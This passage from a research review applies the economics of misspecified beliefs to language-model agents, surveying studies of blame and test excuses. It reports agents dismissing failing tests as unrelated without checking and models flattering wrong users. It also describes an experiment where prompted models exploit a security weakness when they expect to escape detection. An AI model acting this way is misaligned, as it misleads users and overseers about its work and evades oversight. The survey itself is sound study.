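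A second experiment used failures with known causes. One program retrieved evidence, and an agent used it to answer questions about financial reports. The agent was at fault if it answered wrongly despite having sufficient evidence, while incomplete evidence meant the fault lay outside the agent. Three models that Li and colleagues had not trained for the task chose the right diagnosis in 43% to 55% of cases, compared with 42% for always diagnosing a reasoning error. The models were therefore bad at telling the two kinds of fault apart, so they could wrongly blame either the agent or something outside it.

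### Sharing credit and blame

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) studied agents that judged results they had helped to produce. The researchers paired 800 copies of Llama-3.3-70B, using prompts that described different attitudes to risk. Each agent chose one of nine places to look for food. Places further out offered more food but a higher risk of attack by a predator, which the agents had to learn from experience. The pair went to the midpoint of their two choices and shared the result. Each agent then rated its own share of the credit or blame on a five-level scale from 0 to 1. In an earlier study, 764 people had done the same task.

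People claimed more credit for successes than blame for failures, by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.031 for the agents. This gap between people and agents came mostly from the partner who had chosen more cautiously. In that role, people claimed 0.47 of the credit but accepted 0.30 of the blame, while agents gave themselves 0.43 of each.

These agents were less self-serving than people, but the comparison has limits. The agents chose the middle of the scale 74% of the time, so many of their answers may reflect a habit of splitting things equally. Okada and colleagues also tested only one model. Their participants had to divide the blame between themselves and a partner, so they couldn't blame the predator or bad luck, which are closer to the theory's external factor.

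### Blaming the tests

Coding agents often dismiss failing tests. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build software features in two to ten stages, with each stage extending the agent's own earlier code. The agents could run tests but never learned the results of the hidden tests that graded them. The last test an agent ran failed in 367 stages. In 321 of these (87.5%), the agent said the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed before it. Running the same test on the code it started from would have shown whether the failure was old, but the agent had done this in only 23 of the 321 stages.

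Many of these excuses may have been correct. About 45% of the 367 stages passed the hidden tests of the new behaviour. Even if every stage without an excuse passed, at least 120 of the 321 stages with one must have passed too. The agents' own tests were also poor evidence either way, since only 53% of stages that ended with a passing test also passed the hidden tests. The agents' clearer mistake was stating a cause without checking it. The study didn't measure self-estimates, so it cannot show whether the more overconfident agents made more excuses.

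Other studies found little false blame. In *TDD-Agent* (2026), an agent wrote both code and tests, and had to decide which was wrong when they disagreed. Changing correct code to satisfy a bad test, or discarding a good test to keep bad code, accounted for less than 10% of its failures. More often, the code passed the agent's tests but failed hidden tests, because the code and the agent's tests contained the same misunderstanding. This resembles a stable belief because the agent saw the results it expected and had no reason to look for a mistake.

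In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 14 agent setups small programming jobs, including some in which a test and the code disagreed. In their 12 runs, most setups never took a shortcut and then reported the job as done. Three runs per job is weak evidence, but it suggests that agents do not routinely use a doubtful test as an excuse to stop.

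In conversation, models rarely blame anything but themselves for their mistakes. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) examined how six models explained their mistakes in guessing an author's age. They blamed the text or the setup in only 4 of 603 sessions. But the model that criticised its own stereotyping most fluently was also the most affected by it. A model's stated explanation for a failure may therefore be a polite formula rather than the explanation it acts on.

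Models' reports of what influenced them are also unreliable. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found that no leading model it tested could accurately report, across different types of outside information, whether that information had affected its answers. When tool outputs and some other kinds of information had made no difference, Qwen3-8B still credited them in about half of the cases. Experiments on blame therefore need to record what models do after a failure as well as how they explain it.

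### Acting on the explanation

Agents sometimes act on false conclusions about their results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) examined agents that ran their own experiments on training a model. Rerunning the same configuration changed the results more than most deliberate changes did, yet the agents treated many lucky results as improvements. Of 324 follow-up experiments, 194 built on an improvement that was not real. These agents were too optimistic about their latest ideas, whereas misguided learning produces pessimism about the surroundings.

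*ResearchGym* (2026) describes a case closer to the theory. An agent started three training jobs in parallel and found their logs empty. It concluded that the jobs had failed and cancelled all three after 52 minutes. The run scored zero. Cancelling the jobs also removed the evidence that could have corrected the agent's conclusion, as quitting does in the economic model. But other agents in the same study trusted their surroundings too much. One sent more than 55 messages checking on a stalled job without noticing the problem.

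Elsewhere, the link between explanation and action is weak. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) found that agents on research tasks often judged their own results correctly but did not act on those judgments. An agent might record a serious limitation in one part of its report and leave the main claim unchanged. In the food-gathering task, the way Okada and colleagues' agents divided credit and blame did not predict how far they adjusted to their partners, after controlling for the distance between the partners' choices. A capture made people's next choice about 0.36 of a step more cautious than a success did, compared with only 0.04 for the agents.

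Whether such changes would do harm depends on the task. The coding agent in the earlier example solves half of all tasks with sound tests but believes that it solves 90%. With faulty tests on 10% of tasks, it passes 45 tasks in 100 and concludes that half of the tests are faulty. If it then stops re-examining its code after a failure, its success rate on sound tests might fall to 40%. It would then pass 36 tasks in 100 and, still believing that it solves 90%, conclude that 60% of the tests are faulty. Such self-defeating learning can happen here because confidence in the code and distrust of the tests both make re-examination seem pointless, much as the two errors add up in the delegation model.

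Unrepaired errors do harm in long coding jobs. In the FeatureArc experiment, Wang and colleagues found that agents passed the hidden tests of new behaviour in 70% of stages that followed a successful one, but in only 23% of stages that followed a failure. Defects from earlier stages contributed to 73% of later failures. But the agents never saw the results of the hidden tests, and in 95% of the stages after a failure they did not notice the earlier error. The harm therefore grew without any learning, so a decline in an agent's results over time does not by itself show that misguided learning has occurred.

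### A Berk–Nash model of language models

One study, *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), applies the economics of misspecified models to language models. It uses Berk–Nash rationalizability, Esponda and Pouzo's extension of their Berk–Nash equilibrium, which covers behaviour that never settles as well as behaviour that has settled. A set of actions is rationalizable if each action is a best response to some belief that fits the results of actions in the set.

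Their main model concerns sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. The agent can agree with the user or correct the mistake, and it wants approval. The true chances of approval are *p*_S for agreeing and *p*_H for correcting. The agent wrongly assumes that these two chances add up to 1. If it believes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ, it must believe that correcting wins approval with probability 1 − θ. If it agrees a fraction π of the time, the belief that best fits its results is

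θ = π*p*_S + (1 − π)(1 − *p*_H),

and it prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5.

Suppose that agreeing gets approval 60% of the time and correcting gets it 90% of the time. An agent that always agrees concludes that correcting would get approval only 40% of the time, so it keeps agreeing. An agent that always corrects likewise concludes that agreeing would get approval only 10% of the time, and keeps correcting. If both responses usually fail, each failure makes the other response look better, and the agent alternates.

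| Approval for agreeing | Approval for correcting | Agent with the false assumption | Agent with an accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | Corrects | Corrects |
| 60% | 90% | Continues as it began | Corrects |
| 40% | 30% | Alternates | Agrees |
| 90% | 40% | Agrees | Agrees |

Honesty is the only lasting outcome for this agent if correcting wins approval more than half the time and agreeing wins it less than half the time. It is not enough for honesty to win approval more often than sycophancy. Xu and colleagues apply the same mathematics to hallucination, replacing agreement with a fluent falsehood and correction with the truth.

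The researchers tested the predictions on six models from the Qwen, DeepSeek, Gemini and GPT families. At each step, a simulated user stated a false belief, and the model chose whether to agree with it or correct it. The model then received a random satisfaction score of 0 or 1, with a fixed probability of scoring 1 for each response. The researchers tried 100 combinations of these probabilities, with ten runs of 50 steps for each. The model could learn only from the last ten steps, which were included in its prompt.

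The models' choices broadly matched the table. When only one of the two options, correcting the user or agreeing, earned a high reward, the models chose it. Their behaviour varied a lot between runs when both earned high rewards, and they switched most often when both earned low rewards.

These results do not establish that the models held the false assumption, because the researchers recorded the models' choices, not their beliefs. A model that repeats whatever was just rewarded and changes after a failure would also switch most often when both responses are rarely rewarded. A model that began by agreeing and never tried correcting might keep agreeing because it had no evidence about the alternative. The researchers could have distinguished these explanations by asking each model how often it expected the other response to win approval.

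The second experiment concerned deception. A model could report a security weakness for a certain 10 points or exploit it, which earned 100 points if it escaped detection and lost 100 if it did not. Exploiting pays better on average only if the chance of detection is below 45%. The researchers gave each model one of three prompts:

- The "overconfident" prompt told it to put the risk below 10% and rarely change its mind, even after failures. The models exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when detection was certain.
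- The "pessimistic" prompt told it to put the risk above 90%. The models almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk.
- The "conflicted" prompt told it to estimate the risk from its results but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. The models exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop altogether when it passed 45%.

This experiment shows that a prompt can make a model act on a belief that its own results contradict, but not that models hold such beliefs without being instructed to. Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should limit what an agent can believe instead of relying on rewards alone, but the experiment tested beliefs that came from the prompt, not from training.

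Neither experiment tests misguided learning as economists describe it. The "overconfident" agent underestimated a danger in its surroundings rather than overestimating its own ability. Its feedback was also clear, since the record showed whether security had caught it. The study does show that researchers can apply the theory of misspecified models to language models and test its predictions about behaviour. A test of misguided learning would need to hold a model's estimate of its own ability at a chosen level, and similar prompts could do that.

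### Objections to applying the theory

Misguided learning could matter even in a language model that has no memory between sessions. Its false conclusions about the tests disappear when a session ends, but so does any correction to its self-estimate, and the next session may begin with the same overconfidence. A single session could also be long enough for considerable harm. In Götte and Kozakiewicz's guessing game, a single disappointing payoff produced most of the error.

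Many agents now keep notes, which can carry a belief from one session to the next. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), most of the notes that agents saved stated a standing rule for future sessions. Notes that emphasised rigour led all five models to give lower grades to 462 strong mathematical proofs. Notes that emphasised empathy led two Claude Opus models to give higher grades to 538 flawed ones. These agents were grading other people's work, but a note saying that a repository's tests are unreliable could similarly persist after the evidence for it is gone.

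Another objection is that language models do not update their beliefs by Bayes' rule. Akke and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to the latest data. Other models overlook important evidence. In *AdaExploreBench* (2026), agents explored environments whose rules could change. They gave the same description before and after a real change in 36% of the relevant episodes, and GPT-6-Luna did so in 66%.

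Overreaction is not a serious problem for the theory. In the earlier staged examples, an agent that based each new belief only on its latest results reached the same stable belief as one that followed Bayes' rule. With noisier results, the first agent's belief would move around that point instead of settling there. Ignoring evidence is a bigger problem. An agent that does not register a disappointing result has nothing to explain, so it would stay overconfident without becoming pessimistic about its surroundings.

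A third difficulty is that developers keep training their models. The economic model treats ability and the belief about it as fixed, but training can change both, as well as the tendency to blame. Li and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on the financial questions, rewarding it for the right diagnosis and the right answer. Before training, the model blamed circumstances when it was the actor and the agent when it was the observer in 22.7% of cases. After training, it did so in 5.4% of cases, or 16.8% when the reward for the right diagnosis was left out. How a model assigns blame may therefore depend more on what its developers rewarded than on what it has inferred from its results.

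Training could also make false blame permanent. *My FAULT* (2026) describes a method that turns a model's own diagnosis of its errors into penalties during training. In one household task, an agent tried and failed three times to heat a tomato, later assumed it was hot, then examined it and found it cold. About 89% of the penalty fell on the three failed attempts, but some fell on the examination that revealed the mistake. If a model trained this way wrongly blamed its surroundings, its own mistakes might go unpenalized and become more common. This would be a kind of misguided learning, but it would change the agent's ability, which the economic theory does not allow for.

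### A direct test

A search of papers posted since June 2025 found no study that tests the whole argument in language models, though a single search could have missed one. Such a test could combine Marray and colleagues' hidden marker with the fixed feedback that Özyılmaz gave his control group.

In each round, a model would answer 40 hard questions and choose how many routine items to complete, up to 40. The routine items would be easy enough that it always got them right. A marker would credit half of all its correct answers. The model would know that the marker credits a fixed share, but not what share, and would see only its total credit. Its payoff would be the total credit minus *e*²/80, where *e* is the number of routine items it chose to complete. Before choosing *e*, it would state how many hard questions it expected to get right and what share it thought the marker credited.

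Suppose a model gets 10 hard questions right but is certain that it gets 30 right. The marker credits half of all correct answers, and the best number of routine items is 40 times that share, or 20. If the model starts with 20 routine items, it has 30 correct answers and receives a credit of 15. It believes it has 50 correct answers, so it concludes that the marker credits only 30% of them. It then cuts its routine items to 12, and its credit falls to 11. Since it now believes it has 42 correct answers, it lowers its estimate of the marker's share to 26%. As this process repeats, the estimate settles at 25%.

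The control group would make the same choices but always see the credit for 20 routine items, and would know this. Its members could act on their false belief without affecting the evidence. A third group would learn how many hard questions it had really answered correctly, which would remove its overconfidence. The theory predicts these long-run results:

| | Belief about marker's share | Routine items | Payoff |
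|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, sees results of its own choices | 25% | 10 | 8.75 |
| Overconfident, control | 30% | 12 | 9.20 |
| Knows its real score | 50% | 20 | 10.00 |

The results would support the theory if the first group's self-estimates stayed too high, its belief about the marker fell below the control group's, and it completed fewer routine items as a result. The third group should stay close to 50%. The difference of 5 percentage points between the first two groups is small, but researchers can run a language model through thousands of sessions, which is rarely possible with people. They should ask for the estimates in copies of the conversation, as Zhang and colleagues did, so the questions do not influence the choices.

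Several other outcomes would count against the theory, each for a different reason:

- The model's estimate of its own score falls towards 10 and its belief about the marker returns to 50%. It has learned about itself, and any misguided learning was temporary.
- Both estimates stay too high to explain the credit it receives. The model is not fitting its beliefs to its results, like the people in Coutts and colleagues' experiment who overrated themselves without underrating their teammates.
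- It loses faith in the marker but completes as many routine items as before. Its conclusion is false, but it does not act on it.
- The first two groups end with the same belief about the marker. Acting on the false belief has not made it worse, so there is misguided learning but no self-defeating learning.
- The third group underrates the marker as much as the others do. Something other than overconfidence is causing the blame.

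A capable model might also work out how many hard questions it gets right. When it cuts its routine items from 20 to 12, its credit falls from 15 to 11. It loses 4 credits for 8 correct answers, so the marker must be crediting half of its correct answers. The model can then calculate that it gets only 10 hard questions right. The agent in the theory never does this, because it never questions its own ability. Researchers could make the calculation harder by varying the difficulty of the questions between rounds, which would also make the test more like ordinary coding work.
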